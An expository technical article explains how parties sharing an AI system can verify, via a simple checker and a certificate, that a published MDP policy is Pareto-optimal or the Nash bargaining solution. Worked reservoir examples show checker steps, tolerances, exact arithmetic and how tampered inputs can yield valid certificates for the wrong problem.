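# How each party can check that an AI policy is the efficient or bargained one, without trusting the optimizer

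## The claim, the certificate and the parties who must rely on it

When several parties share one AI system, they have to settle how it will act where their interests differ. For example, the system may control the gates of a reservoir that two towns draw on, or balance a power grid that serves households and factories. One approach is for each party to state numerically how much it values each outcome, and for all of them to agree on a rule for combining the numbers. A program called the *optimizer* then searches for the behavior that the rule selects. The result is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. The *operator* is whoever collects the numbers, runs the optimizer and publishes the policy.

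A policy may come with either of two claims. The weaker claim is that no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. The stronger claim is that the agreed bargaining rule picks this policy. A party has good reasons not to take either on trust, because optimizers are complicated programs with bugs, and an operator may favor one party or have its own stake in the outcome. A party could check the claim by solving the problem again, but few parties have the computing power or staff to do that. A *certificate* would let them check it with less work. It is data, published with the policy, that a much simpler program, the *checker*, can use to confirm the claim.

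Hardly any AI system works this way today. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a function from stakeholders' stated preferences to an outcome, and notes that current systems often ignore such preferences completely or give people no way to state them. The model does not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder, and an audit has to treat an operator the same way. Because so few bargained policies exist, most of the evidence on how to audit one comes from neighboring fields such as certified optimization, elections and auctions, and it does not always transfer.

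### Guaranteed safe AI

The research closest to this problem is called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *specification* describes which effects are acceptable. For the reservoir, it might require that the chance of running dry in any year stay below one in a thousand. A *verifier* supplies evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. This evidence can range from ad hoc tests to a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that when the evidence is a formal proof, people don't need to understand the system or the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

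They also think such proofs would let parties cooperate with very little trust, provided every party can inspect the specification and a certificate shows that the system meets it. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. The comparison takes up one paragraph of a position paper and does not address a difficulty with bargained policies. A safety specification like the one for the reservoir concerns only the policy under review, whereas a claim of optimality compares that policy with every other policy the parties could have had. Its certificate therefore has to rule out better alternatives, including ones nobody has listed.

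Bargaining does appear in the program that Dalrymple directed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked for ways to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that meet the weaker claim above, and to find a policy that implements the bargaining solution. That passage is about finding the policy, while another part of the call mentions verification by many actors as a long-term aim for the program's software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams, including one led by Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences and one on privacy-preserving verification.

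In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to, given each person's utilities and the threshold above which that person finds an option acceptable. They require every exclusion to come with a witness, which is a named group of people responsible for it. With 100 people and ten options, one of their rules lets 30 people block an option if they all disapprove of it and there are at least eight options that they all prefer to it. Anyone who holds the preference data can confirm the block by looking up those 30 people. An option that passes has no such witness, because passing means that none of the about $10^{30}$ possible groups blocks it. The claim that a policy is optimal is negative in the same way, since it means that no better policy exists.

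By late 2025 the ARIA program had changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described a general toolkit for mathematical assurance and auditability, in which AI systems write code and a small trusted program checks the accompanying proofs. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the current director, lists bargaining solutions among the open problems and adds that a party who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Ammann also judges early international agreement on requiring such proofs less likely than it had seemed.

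### What the parties bargain over

The world model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a probability distribution for the starting state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. For the reservoir, a state might record the water level and the month, and an action might set how much water each town receives. The transition probabilities would reflect the chances of rain. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include whatever matters from the past.

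A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Party $i$ submits a reward function $r_i(s,a)$, which puts a number on each action in each state from that party's point of view. The party's *utility* from a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$U_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of the same reward now.

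A policy $\pi$ is *Pareto-optimal* if there is no policy $\pi'$ such that

$$U_i(\pi') \ge U_i(\pi) \text{ for every party } i, \quad\text{and}\quad U_j(\pi') > U_j(\pi) \text{ for at least one party } j.$$

Suppose that policy A gives the first town a utility of 10 and the second 2, that policy B gives them 4 and 8, and that no policy does better than a mixture of these two. (In an MDP, a single randomized policy can reproduce the expected utilities of any such mixture.) A policy that yields 5 and 5 is not Pareto-optimal, because an even mixture of A and B yields 7 and 5. But A, B and every mixture of the two are Pareto-optimal. An optimizer that always favored the first town could therefore publish A every time, with a valid certificate of Pareto-optimality.

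A bargaining rule removes that freedom. It needs one more input, the *disagreement point* $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$, which lists the utility each party gets if no agreement comes about. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(U_i(\pi) - d_i\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } U_i(\pi) \ge d_i \text{ for every } i$$

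If some policy gives every party more than its disagreement utility, the solution fixes each party's utility uniquely, although several policies may deliver the same utilities. The solution is always Pareto-optimal. It also does not change if a party multiplies all its utilities by ten, including its disagreement utility, so no party can gain by reporting its utilities on a larger scale. A party could gain this way under a rule that maximized the sum of utilities.

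With disagreement utilities of 1 and 1, the two towns' gains add up to 10 anywhere on the line between A and B. The product of the gains is largest when they are equal, which gives each town a utility of 6. If someone changes the first town's disagreement utility from 1 to 3, the solution moves to 7 and 5. The new policy is still Pareto-optimal and is the exact Nash solution of the altered problem, so a certificate for it would pass every mathematical test.

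All of this assumes that the states and actions can be listed, but a frontier AI model does not come with such a list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that present methods of formal verification cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Today's certificates suit planning and control problems with an explicit model, such as the reservoir or a simplified grid.

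### Finding an answer and checking one

A problem with 100 states and ten actions has $10^{100}$ policies even without randomization. Good algorithms avoid checking every policy, but a party that reruns one still has to trust a complicated program. A party can refute a false claim of optimality simply by showing one better policy, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

The designers of LEDA, a software library of algorithms, ran into the same imbalance. In 1991 the library acquired a program that decides whether a graph (points, or vertices, joined by lines, or edges) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how, in 1993, a researcher sent the developers a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The bug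 had gone unnoticed through years of intensive use, according to *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* (Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt). Users could detect a wrong "no" only if they happened to have such a drawing. The developers concluded that a program should prove its answers in a form that the user can easily check.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, turned this into a general theory. An ordinary program takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$. A *certifying algorithm* returns $y$ together with a witness $w$, and a checker reads all three and accepts only if $w$ proves that $y$ is a correct output for $x$. ("Witness" and "certificate" mean the same thing.)

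An elementary example is deciding whether a graph is *bipartite*, meaning that every vertex can be colored red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. If the graph is bipartite, the witness is such a coloring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each edge have different colors. If it is not, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of edges, which cannot be colored this way. In a loop of five vertices, for example, if the first is red, the second has to be blue, the third red, the fourth blue and the fifth red, but the fifth is joined to the first, which is also red. A graph with 50 vertices has more than $10^{15}$ possible colorings, and one such loop is enough to rule out all of them.

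Finding the loop takes little extra work. The algorithm colors outward from a starting vertex, giving each new neighbor the opposite color and recording which vertex it was reached from. If an edge has two ends of the same color, the algorithm traces both ends back toward the start, and the two paths together with that edge contain an odd loop. The user only needs to know the easy half of the theorem, that an odd loop rules out a two-coloring. The user doesn't need to know how the algorithm works or the harder half, that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd loop.

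A witness can also show that an answer is optimal. Alkassar and colleagues take the problem of pairing up as many vertices as possible along the edges of a graph, with no vertex in two pairs. They show a graph with five pairs and a label on each vertex. Every edge either touches one of four vertices labeled 1 or joins two vertices labeled 2. At most four pairs can include a vertex labeled 1, and there are too few vertices labeled 2 to form more than one pair among themselves. No pairing can therefore have more than $4 + 1 = 5$ pairs, so the one shown is optimal. Certificates for bargained policies also give an upper bound that the published answer reaches, but they use inequalities instead of labels.

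McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms and show that, in principle, every deterministic program can produce witnesses, given a formal proof that it is correct. They acknowledge that this construction is artificial, and for many problems nobody knows a natural witness.

### What an acceptance rests on

The property that protects a party is *soundness*: a checker never accepts a false claim. For a checker $C$, this means that for all $x$, $y$ and $w$,

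$$C(x, y, w) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct output for } x.$$

In a bargaining problem, $x$ is the MDP with the parties' reward functions and the disagreement point, $y$ is the policy, and $w$ is the certificate. McConnell and colleagues were worried about bugs, but an operator may also be dishonest. The guarantee covers both threats because no $w$ can pass the check for a false claim, however it was produced.

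A party learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance, because the checker may reject a correct policy if its certificate is faulty. The party then has reason to refuse the policy until it receives a better certificate, but it hasn't shown that a better policy exists.

Even a short checker can be unsound. Alkassar and colleagues report that an earlier published version of the checker for the pairing problem left out the test that no vertex appears in two pairs. Such a checker could accept a list of five edges that is not a pairing.

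The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the checker's acceptance to establish the claim. The main benefit of a certificate is that it removes the optimizer from this base. The base still includes the checker, the theorem that connects the checker's arithmetic to the claim, and the compiler, operating system and processor. McConnell and colleagues note that a complete verification would have to cover the last three. Dalrymple and colleagues cite cases in which attackers used the physical properties of chips to get into formally verified systems. Ammann expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to read.

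A party that means to rely on a certificate therefore has several separate things to find out.

- *Is the mathematics right?* The conditions that the checker tests must really imply that the policy is Pareto-optimal, or the Nash solution.
- *Is the input mine?* A user of LEDA supplied the graph and knew what it was. Here the operator assembles $x$ from everyone's submissions, and the towns' altered disagreement point shows what a false entry can do while the mathematics stays perfect. The party also needs to know that the policy in the file is the one the system runs.
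- *Is the checker right?* This is the question of soundness, asked of the actual program on the actual machine.
- *Can I tell?* McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker is not enough, and that the user must also find it easy to understand why the witness proves the answer. Almost anyone can follow an odd loop. A party that has to hire an expert to follow the certificate has added the expert to what it trusts.

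### Outside the audit

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. A certificate provides only verification. It confirms that a policy is the best, or the bargained one, for a given world model and given utilities, and it can do so even if that model and those utilities are wrong.

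Dalrymple and colleagues quantify part of the risk from a false world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved to meet a safety specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The bound does not carry over to optimality as it stands, because a small error in the probabilities can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal policies. An explicit model gives the parties something specific to dispute before they sign, but no checker can settle the dispute for them.

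The utilities raise a similar problem. A party has to turn what it wants into a reward for every action in every state, and Casper and colleagues list malleable and incomplete preferences among the unsolved problems of specification. Learning the rewards from a party's behavior does not solve this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, even unlimited data from most sources fit many different reward functions. A strong optimizer makes small errors worse because it maximizes the submitted rewards rather than what the party wants. A party can also misstate its position on purpose. If the first town itself reports a disagreement utility of 3 when the true figure is 1, it receives 7 instead of 6, and every party's checker accepts the result.

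## What the checker computes, step by step

A certificate for the Nash bargaining solution can be a short table of numbers. Suppose the operator publishes a policy $\pi$ for $n$ parties. For each state $s$, the table lists $v_1(s), \dots, v_n(s)$, where $v_i(s)$ is party $i$'s expected discounted reward from $s$ onward under $\pi$. It also lists $V(s)$, an upper bound, over all policies, on a certain weighted sum of the parties' rewards from $s$ onward. With two parties and 100 states, the table has 300 entries.

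To keep the notation short, assume that the system always starts in one state $s_0$, and write $v_i$ for $v_i(s_0)$, which is party $i$'s utility from the policy. (If the starting state is random, averages over its distribution take the place of $v_i(s_0)$ and $V(s_0)$.)

### The five steps

The checker reads the MDP, the reward functions, the disagreement point, the policy and the certificate. It then works through five steps and rejects as soon as a test fails.

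1. Test that the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state are nonnegative and add up to 1. Then confirm the claimed values by testing, for every party $i$ and state $s$, that
$$v_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl[r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s')\Bigr].$$
2. Test that $v_i > d_i$ for every party.
3. Compute the weights $w_i = 1/(v_i - d_i)$.
4. Test, for every state $s$ and every action $a$, that
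$$V(s) \ge \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$
5. Test that $V(s_0) \le n + \sum_i w_i d_i$.

The equations in step 1 set the value of a state equal to the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Because $\gamma < 1$, they have exactly one solution, so numbers that satisfy them are the policy's true values. The checker only has to substitute the numbers, not solve the equations. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) gives a similar reason for supplying more than the policy: a user given only the policy would have to compute its effects, which is harder than testing inequalities.

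The weights in step 3 convert each party's utility into shares of its own gain. If a party gains 4 over its disagreement utility, each unit of its utility has a weight of 1/4. A party that multiplies all its utilities by ten gets a tenth of the weight, so nothing changes in steps 4 and 5.

Step 4 ensures that $V$ is a cap by requiring $V(s)$, in every state, to be at least the weighted reward from any action plus the discounted cap on what follows. Step 5 then requires the cap at the start to be low enough that no policy beats the published one.

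### A worked example

This example reduces the reservoir to a single state. Each day the system releases water either to the first town (action A) or to the second (action B). Action A gives the towns rewards of 5 and 0, and action B gives them 0 and 5. The discount factor is $\gamma = 1/2$, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers simple. The daily weights $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots$ add up to 2, so always playing A yields utilities of 10 and 0, and always playing B yields 0 and 10. The first town has its own well, so the disagreement point is $d = (2, 0)$.

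The two towns' gains always add up to 8, so their product is largest when each gains 4. The towns then have utilities of 6 and 4, which the system achieves by playing A with probability 0.6. The table compares this policy with one that favors the first town.

| Step | A with probability 0.6 | A with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Utilities | 6 and 4 | 8 and 2 |
| 2. Gains | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
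| 3. Weights | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/6 and 1/2 |
| 4. Smallest $V$ that passes | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5. Largest $V$ that passes | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Result | accept | reject |

For the honest policy, step 4 requires $V \ge 5/4 + V/2$ for either action, so $V$ must be at least 2.5. Step 5 allows at most $2 + 2/4 = 2.5$, so $V = 2.5$ is the only value that passes. For the skewed policy, action B alone requires $V \ge 5/2 + V/2$, or $V \ge 5$, but step 5 allows at most $2 + 2/6$, so no value of $V$ passes.

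The skewed policy is still Pareto-optimal, and a variant of the same check confirms it. For this weaker claim, the optimizer chooses positive weights $w_i$ and includes them in the certificate, and step 5 becomes $V(s_0) \le \sum_i w_i v_i$. With both weights equal to 1 and $V = 10$, every mixture of A and B passes.

The check is unsound without the test on probabilities in step 1. Suppose the operator publishes "probabilities" of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The equations then give utilities of 8.75 and 6.25, which no real policy can deliver, yet the remaining steps all pass with $V = 1.6$. The checker also has to test that the transition probabilities in the world model add up to 1.

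### Why an acceptance proves the claim

Take any other policy, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the utilities it gives the parties. It may use memory or randomness in any way. Step 4 holds for whatever action this policy takes on each day, so the checker's inequality applies along its whole path. Chaining the inequality over the first $T$ steps gives

$$V(s_0) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right] + \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_T)\bigr].$$

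As $T$ grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the first becomes the weighted sum of utilities, so $V(s_0) \ge \sum_i w_i u_i$. Together with step 5, this means that $\sum_i w_i (u_i - d_i) \le n$. Writing out the weights turns this into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i - d_i}{v_i - d_i} \le n.$$

Each term compares a party's gain under the other policy with its gain under the published one. On average, then, no alternative improves the parties' gains in percentage terms, a condition economists call *proportional fairness*. According to *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022), the notion comes from research on sharing capacity in communication networks.

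The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means completes the proof. The geometric mean of nonnegative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. For any alternative that leaves every party at or above its disagreement utility,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i - d_i}{v_i - d_i}\right)^{1/n} \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i - d_i}{v_i - d_i} \le 1.$$

The alternative's product of gains is therefore no larger than the published policy's, as the Nash solution requires. The two products are equal only if every ratio is 1, so no other utilities give the maximum product.

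Pareto-optimality follows from the same sum. If an alternative made one party better off and none worse off, every ratio would be at least 1 and one would be larger, so the sum would exceed $n$. *Harm Ratio* (2024) lists both implications as known consequences of proportional fairness.

### Why randomized policies matter

The parties also need to know that an honest optimizer can pass, since a checker that rejected everything would be sound too. An honest optimizer can pass because the utilities that randomized policies achieve form a convex set, meaning that if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. This can be shown using a policy's *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates a textbook theorem that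 each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one randomized policy of the kind used here, and that utilities are linear in the measure. For the related case of long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the possible measures form a polytope (a shape with flat sides) whose corners come from deterministic policies.

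Now suppose $v$ is the true Nash solution and $u$ is any other achievable point. Moving a tiny distance from $v$ toward $u$ cannot increase the product of gains. The derivative of the product's logarithm in that direction is $\sum_i (u_i - v_i)/(v_i - d_i)$, so this sum is at most zero. This is the proportional fairness condition again. The optimizer can then take $V(s)$ to be the largest weighted reward that any policy can collect from $s$, and this choice passes steps 4 and 5.

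If the parties allow only deterministic policies, the set of achievable utilities is no longer convex and the argument fails. Suppose the example had a third action C that gives each town 2, so that always playing C yields 4 and 4. Among the three policies that repeat one action forever, C is the Nash solution. Its gains are 2 and 4, while always playing A gives the second town no gain and always playing B leaves the first town below its disagreement utility. The weights are now 1/2 and 1/4, so action A requires $V \ge 5$, but step 5 allows only 3. The checker rejects the best deterministic policy because step 4 covers every action, and therefore every mixture of actions, and the 60–40 mixture of A and B beats C. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) notes the same asymmetry in dividing a shared resource, where a proportionally fair solution always maximizes the product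 but the solution that maximizes the product may not be proportionally fair.

Parties that don't want to leave their water to chance can sometimes use a fixed rota instead. In the example, a four-day rota of A, B, B, A yields exactly 6 and 4. If the state records the day of the rota, this is a deterministic policy that passes all five steps. Not every mixture has such a short rota.

### How much slack to allow

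With three or more parties, the exact solution may involve irrational numbers, which no file can list in full. Suppose that the achievable gains of three parties are $t$, $1 - t$ and $1 + t$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1. Their product is largest at $t = 1/\sqrt{3}$. The checker therefore needs a tolerance $\epsilon$, and step 5 becomes

$$V(s_0) \le (1+\epsilon)\, n + \sum_i w_i d_i.$$

The ratios now add up to at most $(1+\epsilon)n$, so another policy's product of gains is at most $(1+\epsilon)^n$ times the published policy's. For three parties and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is at most about 0.3% larger.

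A party cares more about its own gain than about the product, and here the guarantee is weaker. Let $x$ be a party's gain under the exact solution divided by its gain under the published policy. The published policy passes the relaxed test against the exact solution, and the exact solution passes the strict test against the published policy. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$x + \frac{1}{x} \le 2 + n\epsilon.$$

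For two parties, applying both inequalities separately gives the exact limit, $x \le 1 + \epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon(1+\epsilon)}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $x$ can be as large as 1.033, so a party could lose about 3% of its gain and every check would still pass. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the loss is at most about 0.1%. The parties should therefore agree on a very small $\epsilon$ before anyone runs the optimizer.

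A small $\epsilon$ need not be hard for an honest operator to meet. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) proves that, when dividing a budget among public projects, an allocation whose product is close to the maximum is also close to proportionally fair. The operator can therefore certify an answer that falls just short of the optimum, and can run the optimizer longer if the parties want a smaller $\epsilon$.

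### Exact arithmetic

Most numerical software uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. An honest certificate with $\epsilon = 0$ passes step 5 with exact equality, so a rounding error in the last digit can make the checker reject a certificate it should accept, or accept one it should reject.

Solvers deal with this by accepting small violations. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the release paper of a widely used optimization program, explains that floating-point solvers by design cannot guarantee that accumulated rounding errors don't invalidate their results. In an MDP, small violations add up over time, so if each inequality in step 4 may fail by $\delta$, another policy's weighted utility can exceed $V(s_0)$ by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a tolerance of one in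 a million allows an excess of up to one in a thousand. For two parties this has the same effect as $\epsilon = 0.0005$, which could let a loss of about 2% of a party's gain go undetected.

A checker avoids rounding errors by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. In *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2017), Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy released a checker for optimization results that does all its calculations this way. The file reader must also be exact. SCIP's exact mode has its own readers because reading 0.1 as a floating-point number changes the problem before any calculation begins.

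Exact fractions can become very long, and the solution of 100 linear equations may need hundreds of digits per number even if the inputs have only three. An optimizer can avoid this by computing in floating point and then shifting its results so that the checker's inequalities hold. If it lowers the claimed values slightly, step 1 can test that each $v_i(s)$ is at most the right-hand side. Then $v_i$ is a lower bound on the party's true utility, which is enough for the soundness proof. Raising $V$ by $c$ in every state adds slack of $(1-\gamma)c$ to each inequality in step 4. The rounded numbers are short and the checker still tests them exactly, so the only drawback is a small $\epsilon$ in step 5.

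Exact arithmetic does not protect against ordinary programming errors. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found four current logic solvers that sometimes wrongly report that a problem has no solution. Philipp also found a fifth whose proofs are valid, but for a different problem from the one it was given.

### What the check costs

For a problem with two parties, 100 states and ten actions, step 4 tests 1,000 inequalities. Each involves up to 100 possible next states, so the step takes about 100,000 multiplications. Step 1 takes slightly more if the checker first averages the transition probabilities over the policy's actions. The whole check takes about 250,000 multiplications, two or three times the number of transition probabilities in the input file. Each additional party adds about 11,000 multiplications.

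Finding the policy means solving a convex optimization problem with 1,000 unknowns, one for each pair of state and action. A standard method needs around ten million multiplications per round and a few dozen rounds, so it does roughly a thousand times as much work as the checker. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (Basu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar gap for linear programs, in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The time to check a certificate grows with the square of the problem's dimension, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves linear programs that fast. With 100 states, a laptop could do either job in seconds, but the difference starts to matter with millions of states.

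The check still has to visit every state, which rules it out for some AI applications. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), the policy writes a statement on behalf of a group, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each state is the text so far. The method finds the distribution over complete statements that maximizes the product of the members' utilities and derives the policy from it. If the operator lists the candidate statements and disagreement utilities are zero, a checker only needs to confirm that the ratios $u_i/v_i$ add up to at most $n$ for each candidate. But a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows $10^{60}$ texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check. A certificate for a short list of candidates doesn't rule out a better statement outside the list.

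### Existing certificates for MDPs

Of the implemented certificates, those of Baier and colleagues come closest to the five-step check. They cover questions with several objectives, such as whether some policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping its chance of an error at or below 0.2. If the answer is yes, the certificate is essentially an occupancy measure. If the answer is no, it consists of one number per state and one weight per objective. These must satisfy an inequality for every state and action, and one more at the starting state. The conditions have the same form as steps 4 and 5, where the numbers correspond to $V$ and the weights to $w$.

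Baier and colleagues derive their certificates from Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear algebra. It implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them yields a contradiction such as $0 \ge 1$. The certificates cover the probability of reaching certain states and long-run average rewards, but not discounted rewards. The gap is small, since discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to stopping the process with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

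Producing a certificate took little time in the study's experiments on an ordinary desktop computer. For a network protocol with 14,727 states, solving the linear program took about half a second on average, and no model in the study averaged more than two seconds. Building the model took much longer, over a minute in the slowest case.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that stores all probabilities as exact fractions and handles requirements about behavior over time, such as visiting some state again and again. For many of the 165 test cases, producing certificates at most doubled the running time, although a few took far longer. These certificates grow in proportion to the size of the MDP but exponentially with the number of objectives, because a certificate may have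 to show which combinations of requirements cannot be met together. The five-step check avoids this exponential growth because each party submits a reward function, and rewards add up. Parties that want to bargain over requirements such as "never let the reservoir run dry twice in a year" may need larger certificates.

### When decisions are all-or-nothing

Some choices don't allow mixtures. The towns may refuse to choose a dam site by lottery, or they may insist on a deterministic policy. The optimizer must then solve an *integer program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The five-step check may fail for the true optimum, as it did for action C, and the available certificates are much longer.

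Cheung and colleagues developed VIPR, a format that lists statements for a checker to verify one after another. Linear programs need only one rule, which is to multiply the given inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up. Suppose the task is to minimize $2x + y$ subject to $5x - y \ge 2$ and $3x - 2y \le 1$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $2x + y \ge 1$, so no solution has a value below 1. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 1 and $-1$.

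Integer programs need further rules. One is rounding up, so a whole number that is at least 1/4 must be at least 1. Another is splitting into cases. A whole number $x_1$ is either at most 0 or at least 1, so a conclusion derived under each assumption holds without either. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two variables and three constraints that has no whole-number solution. The eleven-line proof splits on $x_1$, splits one of those cases again on $x_2$, and reaches the contradiction $0 \ge 1$ in all three branches.

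Larger problems can need far more time and storage. Cheung and colleagues tested 107 standard problems with a limit of one hour and 10 gigabytes each. In the easier group of 57, the solver finished 39 with a certificate. For those 39, solving and writing the certificate took 48 seconds on average, and checking it took 11.5 seconds. The certificate file averaged 77 megabytes, or 34 after a program removed unneeded lines. Across both groups, 17 problems hit the 10-gigabyte limit. Basu and colleagues note that for some families of problems, certificates built from rounding steps provably grow exponentially with the size of the input.

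*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows what is feasible now by proving a case of a conjecture about families of sets. According to earlier work, a single certificate for this case would have exceeded a terabyte. The paper divides the problem into 38 parts, whose certificates total 14 gigabytes. Solving took about 11.5 hours of computing time in total, and checking took 33 minutes. No certificate covers the division itself, so a reader has to rely on a mathematical proof and on a separate script that confirms the parts cover the whole problem.

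Exact solving is also slow. SCIP's exact mode takes about ten times as long as its normal mode, and in one comparison it solved 161 benchmark runs within two hours while the normal mode solved 342. The exact mode's VIPR certificate generally proves optimality only for the problem that remains after *presolving*, the first stage, in which the solver simplifies its input. An error at that stage could yield a valid certificate for a problem the parties didn't submit.

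VIPR also requires a linear objective, and the product of gains is not linear. VIPR can still handle Pareto-optimality directly. The solver maximizes the sum of all utilities among policies that give each party $i$ at least $v_i$, and the published policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if that maximum equals $\sum_i v_i$. To certify the Nash solution of an all-or-nothing problem, the optimizer would have to approximate the product with linear pieces, and the parties would have to agree on how large an error to accept.

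## Tying the certificate to what each party submitted

The five-step check can't confirm that the problem in the input file is the one the parties posed. In the reservoir example, the correct outcome gives the two towns utilities of 6 and 4, but an operator who prefers another outcome only has to change a number in the file.

### Valid certificates for the wrong problem

Suppose the operator records the first town's disagreement utility as 0 instead of 2, as if the town had no well. The Nash solution of the altered problem gives each town 5, so both weights are 1/5, and $V = 2$ passes steps 4 and 5. If the first town repeats the check with the true disagreement point $(2, 0)$, the gains are 3 and 5, so the weights are 1/3 and 1/5. Action A then requires $V \ge 10/3$, but step 5 allows at most 8/3, so no certificate for this policy can pass against the true input.

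The first town can catch that change by looking at its own entry. That check doesn't help if the operator instead raises the second town's disagreement utility from 0 to 2. The altered disagreement point is $(2, 2)$, and the outcome is again 5 and 5. The first town's entry still matches what it submitted, but the town loses a sixth of its utility.

The operator could also invent a third party with the same rewards and disagreement utility as the second town. The optimizer then maximizes $(u_1 - 2)(10 - u_1)^2$, which gives the first town $u_1 = 14/3 \approx 4.67$. Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that replicating the players in a two-person problem produces exactly the outcomes of a Nash rule with unequal weights. The invented party doubles the second town's bargaining power.

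A mistake with units has a similar effect. Doubling all of the first town's numbers would not change the outcome, but suppose the operator doubles the town's rewards and leaves its disagreement utility at 2. The optimizer then maximizes $(2u_1 - 2)(10 - u_1)$, where $u_1$ is the town's utility in its own units, and the town gets 5.5.

The operator can get the same result without changing either town's submission, by setting the discount factor in the world model to 3/4 instead of 1/2. The daily weights then add up to 4 instead of 2, so every utility in the file doubles while the disagreement point stays the same. The certified policy plays A with probability 0.55. Under the correct discount factor, the first town again gets 5.5.

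| Change to the file | True utilities under the certified policy | First town's entry intact? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 4 | yes |
| First town's disagreement utility 0 instead of 2 | 5 and 5 | no |
| Second town's disagreement utility 2 instead of 0 | 5 and 5 | yes |
| Extra party that copies the second town | 4.67 and 5.33 | yes |
| First town's rewards doubled, disagreement utility still 2 | 5.5 and 4.5 | no |
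| Discount factor 3/4 instead of 1/2 | 5.5 and 4.5 | yes |

### What the record has to fix

The parties therefore need a record that pins down everything an operator could change:

- every party's reward function;
- every party's disagreement utility, in the same units as its rewards;
- the roster of parties;
- the world model, including the discount factor, the starting state and the physical meaning of each state and action;
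- the bargaining rule, including any weights and the tolerance $\epsilon$;
- the policy that the system actually runs.

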